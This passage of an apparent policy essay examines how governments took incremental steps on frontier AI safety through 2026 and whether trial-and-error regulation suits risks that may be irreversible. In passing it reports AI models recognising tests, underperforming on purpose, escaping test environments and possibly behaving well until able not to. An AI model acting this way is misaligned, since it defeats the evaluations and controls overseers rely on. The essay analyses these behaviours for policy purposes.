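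Much larger sums went into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. It soon announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

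The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. Both groups oppose corporate lobbying, but they took their figures from the companies' own declarations.

None of this spending proves influence. The totals include lobbying on copyright, data centres and government contracts, and most of OpenAI's budgets rose several-fold as the company grew. Changes made to a text just after companies complained about it are more useful evidence. California's legislators made their late cuts to SB 53 to satisfy opponents, and the Trump administration shortened the review period in its 2026 order after industry complaints of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). These changes strongly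 suggest that companies made particular steps smaller.

But concessions don't necessarily satisfy opponents. Leicht observed that many critics of SB 1047 kept opposing it after its sponsors had made substantial changes, and predicted that they would be better organised next time. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, doubts that Congress will "ever bite the hand that feeds it". He overstates the case, since Congress refused to block state AI laws in 2025 even though large companies wanted it to.

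### Rival explanations for small steps

Industry pressure usually needs something to work with. There are at least four reasons why governments might have taken small steps anyway.

Officials could not require a reliable method for aligning AI because nobody had one, so they asked for tests, plans and disclosures. This explains the content of the rules quite well, but it is a weaker explanation for why they were so modest, because a government that can't make a technology safe can still license it, tax it or limit how fast companies develop it.

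Scientists disagreed about the danger, so a minister who had heard both Russell and LeCun could sensibly have chosen a modest measure that would produce more information. But if that disagreement had also driven the reversals, we would expect officials to have cited the sceptics when they withdrew a measure, and they mostly cited innovation. Newsom's veto is a partial exception because he called for better evidence.

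Slow legislative procedure, with its many obstacles, is a good explanation for the record of the US Congress, where a minority of senators can block most bills. It does not explain why Labour did not introduce its AI bill in Britain, where it had a majority of more than 170 seats. It also does not explain measures that an American president can adopt or cancel with a signature, and it hardly applies to China.

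Economic competition fits more cases than any other explanation. France wanted to protect Mistral, Britain wanted good relations with Washington, Canada's new minister wanted growth, and China's leaders put development first. But competition was just as intense in 2026, when the US became much stricter. Politicians also risk nothing by citing competition, so they may have another reason.

Leicht's account suggests how the difficulty of the problem and ordinary politics may have worked together. A rule about future dangers creates paperwork and delay at once, while its benefits come later and are hard to notice, because they consist of disasters that didn't happen. Companies can therefore describe precisely what they would lose, while supporters can't point to anyone the rule has helped and, with alignment, can't even promise that it would work. On this view, the problem's difficulty leaves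 officials' measures badly defended against attack, rather than making officials give up on the problem.

### Deepfakes and child safety

If governments also moved by small steps on AI problems with known remedies, the difficulty of alignment does little to explain their small steps on frontier safety.

Sexual deepfakes have an obvious remedy, which is to ban them and make websites take them down. The US Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, eleven months after its sponsors introduced it, which was fast for Congress. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2. The act made publishing such images a federal crime and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a complaint. The removal duty is firm, but the step was modest because nearly every state already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent.

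Online child safety legislation moved more slowly. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who both later questioned witnesses at the 2023 hearings on AI, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but that Congress ended without a House vote on it.

The closest comparison is in California. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law requiring companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. On the same day, he again preferred the smaller measure, vetoing a stronger bill that would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms. Keeping children away from a product is a familiar remedy that requires no scientific breakthrough.

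These comparisons are imperfect because deepfakes have identifiable victims, several large platforms supported the federal law, and making a chatbot behave well with an unhappy teenager is itself partly an alignment problem. Still, governments took small steps whether or not a remedy existed. When a remedy was known, they seem to have acted faster and more firmly, but not much more boldly.

We can work out how little the small steps tell us about difficulty. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose small steps are 90 percent likely if the difficulty of alignment matters to governments, and 80 percent likely if it doesn't, because lobbying, competition and slow legislatures would produce them anyway. Someone who starts with even odds and then observes small steps should conclude that the probability that difficulty matters is

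(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.53, or 53 percent.

This observation raised the estimate by three percentage points. The same observation in five countries would raise it to about 64 percent if they had acted independently, but they didn't. New York copied California, Britain watched what Washington did, and all of them were competing in the same industry.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that small steps were 80 percent likely without the difficulty. If they were only 30 percent likely, observing them would raise the estimate to 75 percent. The record on child safety is a reason to prefer the 80 percent figure.

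### Would governments have acted anyway?

In November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that people worried about AI had underestimated how others would respond. He criticised "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the idea that society would ignore the danger until it was too late. Biden's order, the summit, the Senate hearings and the extinction statement all suggested otherwise, and they had come while AI was still doing little harm.

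Barnett expected regulators to adjust as evidence about the difficulty of alignment accumulated. He argued that people think ahead and often listen to experts, and that they naturally care about not being killed by machines. He also argued that AI would become more capable over years, which would give researchers time to demonstrate and study failures. He gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that the US would, before 2035, adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He worried more about clumsy regulation than about none, and urged advocates to focus on its quality.

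In comments on a copy of Barnett's post, several readers replied that governments had not come to take AI risk seriously on their own. Ulrik Horn suggested that the new policies might be partly the result of money and work from effective altruists, a movement that had funded research on AI risk for years, and that politicians might lose interest if that support stopped. Siebe Rozendal added that this earlier work had made it easier for respected scientists such as Bengio and Hinton to study the arguments and speak openly.

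Both sides can be right about different policies. China regulated chatbots, and the European Commission drafted the AI Act, without much influence from advocates worried about losing control of AI, so governments probably would have regulated AI anyway. But those rules covered content and product safety. The parts of Biden's executive order on self-replication and evading human control look much more like the advocates' work. Without the advocates, governments might have adopted just as many rules, but fewer aimed at alignment.

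Harrison Durland raised a different doubt, that governments might delay the promised action, water it down or turn to less serious risks before moving on to the next crisis. He asked how often such political talk had led to real action in the past. For the following two years, Durland's worry described events better than Barnett's optimism did, though Barnett's forecast has eight years left to run. Governments didn't ignore the subject, but between late 2024 and the end of 2025 American policy loosened while the evidence about deception and evaluation awareness became more worrying.

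### What changed in 2026

The events of 2026 are a better test of whether evidence changes what governments do. Washington acted first, in response to a demonstration of what a model could do. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos prompted the administration to speed up policy work it had already begun. Officials saw an opportunity as well as a danger, and pressed for more federal agencies to get the model so they could look for flaws in their own networks.

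The June order was mild on paper, but ten days later, on 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for every customer. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

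The US directive to suspend access to Fable 5 was a response to evidence, but the evidence seems to have been thin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said a narrow trick had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* (2026) also found that the reports behind the decision described abilities already available in older, open-source and Chinese models. Officials may have had classified information that would make the decision look better.

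Jordan Rae Kelly, who worked on cyber incidents at the White House in Trump's first term, told CyberScoop that the administration had been through "an education over the last 19 months". That is the most favourable reading, and it has some support, since the same officials who had dismissed safety rules now wanted to examine models before release. But they did not describe the change as a correction. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, still called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

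The change of mind was also limited to security. At about the same time, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes "contradictory impulses" in the administration's approach. These are easier to understand if officials had changed their view of hacking but not of regulation.

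The incidents of that summer, in which models broke out of tests, came after the order and the export controls, so they can't have caused either. They did lead to the EU's formal questions and California's hearing, and along with that autumn's wave of cyberattacks, they helped push AI risk up the agenda in Britain.

The capabilities and incidents of 2026 moved governments further than the warnings of 2023 had. The warnings produced reporting duties, declarations and testing institutes, whereas in 2026 the US government took a commercial model away from its users within hours of issuing an order. But the earlier warnings addressed alignment more directly, while the American response in 2026 was mostly about hacking. Hacking has familiar remedies, such as finding flaws early and fixing them, and governments moved fastest where they knew what to do. This pattern gives the neglect hypothesis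 some support, although the size of the steps does not.

The older measures also made the newer ones easier. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the federal review could build on evaluations by CAISI, the successor to Biden's safety institute. The American experience supports Leicht's 2024 argument that advocates should have put their effort into such institutions. Leicht also argued that they should have waited for more tangible risks before seeking binding rules. That advice looks weaker in Europe, where officials could demand answers in August 2026 only because legislators had passed a binding law before the danger was visible.

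Congress may act next. In December three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, announced the chamber's first caucus devoted to the safety of advanced AI, and Senators Bernie Sanders and Elissa Slotkin called for a pause in development. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, so if Congress passes a law, it will be hard to tell whether the incidents or the election caused it. Republican votes for the law would be the best evidence that the incidents mattered, because a change of majority can't explain them.

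## Can small steps work when one error may be irreversible?

Whatever their motives, governments mostly took small steps on frontier AI. Lindblom's method of small steps assumes that officials can make a mistake, notice it and try again. That assumption probably holds for most of what AI does, but a few possible mistakes might leave nobody able to try again.

### The argument and its premises

The case for small steps goes roughly like this:

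1. Officials know too little about the problem to choose the right policy in advance.
2. Each small step gives them feedback on how well the policy works.
3. If a step turns out badly, they can correct it before it does unacceptable damage.
4. So they should take small steps, watch the results and adjust.

Researchers clearly still know little about how to make frontier AI safe. Watney gives an example in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. Two or three years ago, AI safety researchers generally wanted developers to include alignment research in training data, so that models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because the same texts can teach a model to evade the safeguards they describe. If that view is right, a law requiring the old practice would now be making models less safe.

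Feedback is patchier. Officials learned a lot from the incidents of 2026, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Governments may also never hear about some incidents. Herbosch illustrates the risk of underreporting with two further cases from 2026, one involving RubyGems, a public software library, and the other an Australian government health portal. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" and wanted compulsory reporting, with the ability to investigate, in place before the next major incident.

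Developers have so far been able to correct most errors, such as the flaws that American testers found in ChatGPT Agent. But nobody could correct an error that killed the people who would have fixed it or put a model permanently beyond their control.

The political scientist Ian Lustick argued in 1980 that Lindblom had treated complex problems as too much alike. Small steps work less well, on Lustick's account, under four conditions:

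- **Thresholds.** Several steps do no harm, and then one more causes a sudden change. In the British institute's tests, for example, models could already do part of what self-replication requires. If they master the rest, the danger could rise abruptly.
- **Delayed effects.** A policy looks successful for years before the damage appears. A misaligned model might similarly behave well until it has an opportunity not to.
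- **Connected parts.** Officials cannot change one part of the problem and leave the rest alone. Limits on American developers, for example, also affect competition with China.
- **Little slack.** There are too few spare resources to absorb a mistake. Rich countries can absorb a bad chatbot or a data leak, but they have no spare civilisation.

Frontier AI meets each condition to some degree. Small steps can still be useful, but officials can't rely on the next one being as safe as the last.

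### Twenty trials

An invented example makes the problem clearer. Suppose developers run 20 successive trials of new models, and each trial independently carries a 1 percent chance of irreversible disaster. The total chance is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18, or about 18 percent.

Each trial looks fairly safe, but the whole series is slightly more dangerous than one round of Russian roulette. After a fatal trial, nobody is left in a position to use what was learned.

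The successful trials don't teach much either. Suppose officials begin by thinking it equally likely that the risk per trial is 1 percent or only 0.1 percent. After ten trials without a disaster, they should put the probability of the higher figure at

0.99^10 ÷ (0.99^10 + 0.999^10) ≈ 0.48, or 48 percent.

They began at 50 percent, so ten successes have taught them almost nothing. "Nothing terrible has happened yet" is weak evidence about rare disasters.

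Warning signs change the calculation. Suppose the fifth trial produces a harmless failure that exposes the cause, and developers find a remedy that cuts the later risk to 0.1 percent per trial. The total chance of disaster becomes

1 − (0.99^5 × 0.999^15) ≈ 0.06, or about 6 percent.

If the same warning comes only in the fifteenth trial, the total risk is about 14 percent. If it comes in the fifth but nobody has a remedy, continuing the trials unchanged leaves the total risk at 18 percent, while stopping after the fifth limits it to about 5 percent.

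The last case is the most relevant to alignment. Developers may see a warning, understand it and still not know how to fix the model. Assuming a constant risk is also a simplification, since more capable models can probably do more damage. That makes early warnings more valuable, provided early models fail in the same ways as later ones.

### Lindblom's reply

According to *Lindblom's lament*, by 1979 Lindblom could claim with some justification that most policy problems left no alternative to small steps and trial and error. To plan comprehensively for frontier AI, officials would have to know what future models could do, which even the developers often discover only after training.

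Lindblom's reply is a strong one to anyone with a master plan but a weaker one to someone who wants to stop, because a government can halt an activity without comparing every possible policy. The government would still have to predict what other countries would do and what people would lose. Lindblom's reply also gives no reason to prefer the small steps governments took over more careful ones.

### Too early to know, too late to control

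In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what became known as the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Collingridge, who drew heavily on Lindblom, wanted people to choose technologies that tolerate mistakes. He advised them to keep several options open, prefer options that are easy to correct, and continue looking for errors after a technology is established. Warning signs of an inflexible technology include long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure, and data centres have all four. The models are more flexible because developers replace them within months, but businesses and ministries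 that build their work around AI find it harder to stop using it.

Collingridge thought competition makes things worse because rivals race to improve the same technology and stop exploring others. He concluded that people should avoid decisions they can't take incrementally. So a committed incrementalist could oppose building a system whose failure would be irreversible.

The dilemma is often milder in practice. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points to nuclear power and civil aviation, where operators built in several layers of protection and regulators had relatively few facilities to watch. Frontier AI is partly similar, since a handful of companies train the leading models. But it also has three features that the article finds make risks harder to manage: the causes of the risks are newly identified, the risks depend on how people respond to the technology,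 and the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined.

Aaron Wildavsky, who had argued that no fixed size makes a step small, thought that excessive caution was dangerous too. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he criticised "trial without error", the demand that a technology's problems be solved before anyone introduces it. People often discover those problems only by using the technology, and they learn to avoid large dangers by accepting small ones. If the tiniest chance of catastrophe were enough to forbid a trial, almost any innovation would be forbidden.

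Wildavsky's point holds for most uses of AI but is less persuasive for the most advanced models, where the feared error is large and its probability isn't obviously tiny. Anthropic now rates the risk "low", up from "very low".

### How to regulate a risky technology

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), Morone and Woodhouse offer the most useful middle position. Both had worked for Lindblom at Yale. They asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, and examined toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and global warming.

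Morone and Woodhouse concluded that ordinary trial and error works well when errors are bearable and understandable feedback arrives fairly promptly. Where either condition fails, regulators have to change the method. They found five strategies in use, though seldom all together. The best example was recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s many people feared that altered bacteria would escape and start an epidemic.

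| Strategy | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Frontier AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect against the worst outcome | Ban the riskiest experiments and contain the rest | Isolated test environments, which some models escaped |
| Err on the side of caution | Strict precautions before any evidence of harm | Developers can usually release a model unless someone finds a reason not to |
| Test the danger directly | Experiments on worst-case scenarios | Government and company tests, which models may recognise |
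| Set priorities | Gravest dangers and most commonly used bacterium first | Computing thresholds that miss some leading models |
| Learn from experience | Rules relaxed gradually as evidence came in | Incident reports with large gaps |

Regulators protected people first and relaxed the rules as they learned more, so an early mistake was likely to mean too much caution. With frontier AI, most governments began with few restrictions and planned to add more if the evidence required it. Both approaches are incremental, but the order affects who loses out when regulators know too little.

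Genetic engineering was an easier problem than frontier AI. Scientists could test the worst cases in a sealed laboratory, and bacteria can't recognise a test and change their behaviour. Morone and Woodhouse also admitted that the good American record might partly reflect luck. They left out harm that people cause on purpose, so their evidence is of little use for judging the risk of terrorists using AI.

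One recommended response to delayed feedback is to try several methods in parallel. The Manhattan Project did not have time to try one method of enriching uranium, wait for the result and then try another, so it pursued several at once. Watney similarly suggests chartering two or three organisations to pursue the same mission in different ways. This approach would suit alignment research better than the release of dangerous models, because running several risky trials at once increases the risk as well as the learning.

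### Laws and models at different speeds

A warning is useful only if someone can respond in time. The table shows how long some of the main measures took. For the executive measures, the time is measured from the government's announcement, because it is hard to date when private drafting began.

| Measure | Proposed or announced | In effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order restricting two Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | The same day | Hours |
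| Biden's reporting requirement | October 2023 | January 2024 | 3 months |
| British institute, from taskforce funding | April 2023 | November 2023 | 7 months |
| Seoul promise to publish frameworks | May 2024 | February 2025 deadline | 9 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU duties on general-purpose AI | December 2022 | August 2025; enforceable August 2026 | 32 months; 44 months |

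OpenAI released GPT-4 three months after EU governments first agreed to cover general-purpose AI, and GPT-5 in the month the EU's duties for such AI began. Developers have since sped up. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 had followed by November, about one every two and a third months on average. At that rate, a developer would announce roughly nine new versions in the time it took New York's bill to become law and take effect.

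This comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because legislators can write a law that covers future models instead of passing a new one for each release. The delay matters most when a new model shows that the law is wrong. For example, California needs new legislation to lower its computing threshold, whereas South Korea's government can change its threshold by decree.

The quickest measures are also the easiest to cancel, since they depend on an executive decision or a company's promise. Legislation lasts longer but takes one to four years. Governments can partly avoid this trade-off by passing a law that lets a regulator change technical details quickly, as the EU did.

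### Reversible rules, irreversible technologies

The five-question test checks whether a government can undo its own measure. This is different from whether anyone can undo what developers do while the measure is in force or after the government drops it.

Reversing a policy may not undo its effects. Suppose a government lifts a ban on publishing the weights of advanced models and restores it a month later. People around the world will still have copies of every model published that month.

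A model that stays on its developer's servers is much easier to withdraw, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed. But switching off a model doesn't repair damage it has already done or remove stolen copies.

A light policy that is easy to repeal can be the riskier choice if it lets developers do something permanent. The EU's rules are hard to repeal, but they include a power to recall models, which helps keep a model's release reversible. A recall wouldn't remove copies that people already run on their own computers.

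### The evidence dilemma and if-then commitments

In Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma", governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm first. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but AI is changing much faster than most of the technologies he studied.

Regulating too early is easier to correct than acting too late. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement with a signature, but nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control over AI. Still, early rules can become entrenched. Several later laws copied Biden's computing threshold, for example, and now miss some leading models. The dilemma also only describes the problem and doesn't show how to choose between the two mistakes.

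Holden Karnofsky, who later led the revision of Anthropic's safety policy, proposed if-then commitments as a way around the dilemma in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer or government decides in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model reaches a particular dangerous capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model or, where necessary, developing it further.

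People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on a commitment about what to do if it does. Someone who expects it never to arrive should expect the commitment to impose very little burden. Such a commitment would pass Lindblom's test of a good policy.

But an if-then commitment works only if testers notice that a model has reached the threshold, which is harder if the model recognises tests or underperforms on purpose. Companies also need a safeguard to apply at that point, and they have few against loss of control. Where none exists, the only remaining response is to stop, which Anthropic no longer promises to do alone. If-then commitments are therefore much more credible when a government can enforce them on every competitor.

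### Building options early

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on the ability to regulate later. They expect building this ability to take years, so governments that wait for unmistakable evidence will probably start too late. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, definitions that officials can update, testing before release and better security for model weights.

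The proposal is radical mainly in its budget. They argue that if AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing could be worth its cost. By that standard, governments have spent very cautiously. Watney estimates that the American testing centre would need only about $84 million a year to carry out its part of Trump's AI Action Plan.

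Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, takes a similar view. The essay's title comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the only safeguards against dangerous technologies were "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Watney points out that governments had about 25 years to build institutions for nuclear weapons and took 18 years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric testing. With AI they may have only a few years, so Watney wants them to learn much faster and be ready to adopt measures that would seem radical today.

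Small first steps could grow into such measures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a path on which companies first notify a government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before they begin. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades to build. The plan also assumed that progress would keep requiring more and more computing power, and Belfield acknowledged that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the plan. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's 2026 models suggests that this has started to happen.

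The main objection to preparing options and then waiting is that a government may use them too late. Even with excellent experts and full legal powers, it might fail to act in time because the decisive model looked safe or ministers hesitated. Winter and Bullock's measures would clearly improve a government's chances, but they don't settle when it should use its powers.

### Resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience. By this they mean acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They group the measures into four kinds:

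- Strengthen society generally, for example by protecting a free press and fair labour markets.
- Build technical and institutional capacity, including expertise in government and research on AI risks.
- Prepare specific defences, such as early warning systems, incident reports and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- Spread access and control widely, including through open models and competing regulators.

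They expect most of these to help however AI develops, but concede that the last kind could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They oppose nonproliferation policies, which restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because the knowledge to build it is already widespread and because everyone would then depend on the same few models. A flaw in one could affect thousands of products at once.

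Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that a system would have to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone trusted it with consequential ones. The break-ins of 2026 weaken this argument, because they happened during tests, before anyone had decided to trust the models with real systems. But people noticed the break-ins and the damage was limited, which is roughly what resilience is supposed to achieve.

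*AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection, that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. It nevertheless suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct, because defenders must keep up with attackers. Governments can therefore adopt much of the resilience programme without settling how dangerous AI will become.

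In 2026 the two published another essay on the subject, about the downsides of drastic state action, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces. Stephen Downes, a commentator who disagrees with the essay, summarises its objections: such interventions restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, burden some who aren't directly responsible, and bypass normal government. The American order against Anthropic's models is a good example of bypassing normal government. The first objection is less convincing when the harm is irreversible, because a government that waits for it to happen can't undo it, and resilience only helps if people survive.

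### A halt to development

Supporters of a halt think some trials shouldn't take place at all. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They called for an international halt and argued that humanity would get no second attempt at aligning a superintelligence. If they are right, people can't learn to align one by trial and error.

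Morone and Woodhouse call prohibition the safest and most costly way to prevent a catastrophe. The United States took this approach when it banned fluorocarbons in aerosol sprays based on scientific theories, before there was direct evidence of harm to the ozone layer. But manufacturers could still sell sprays without fluorocarbons, whereas halting frontier AI would mean giving up the product itself.

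A halt would delay or prevent benefits such as new medicines, and for some people the harm from a delay would be irreversible too. Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent. If every option carries some risk, a rule against taking risks forbids all of them, including the halt. "Better safe than sorry" therefore fails as a complete theory, but a government can still decide that one risk is much worse than another.

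Enforcement is a bigger problem. Winter and Bullock expect authoritarian states to continue the research if democracies stop, and they wrote in April 2026 that an international ban had no realistic chance in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor add that as training becomes cheaper, governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to find people who ignored the rules. A halt limited to the few frontier developers would be easier to enforce, but others would eventually catch up.

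The effect of a pause also depends on what it stops. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by Encode, warns that barriers to releasing models do nothing about the risks of using them inside the companies, and delay outside experts' access. This is a good objection to a ban on release alone, including Anthropic's pause of November 2026. A halt to training would partly meet the objection because the more capable model would not exist, though companies could still use the models they had.

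A halt would be a large step, but legislators could make it reversible by giving it an expiry date. It would be harder to decide what evidence justified ending it. Genetic engineers could run worst-case experiments and relax their restrictions when the results were reassuring. AI researchers do not yet have an alignment test they trust, so a government could end a halt on a fixed date or under political pressure but could not show that the danger had passed.
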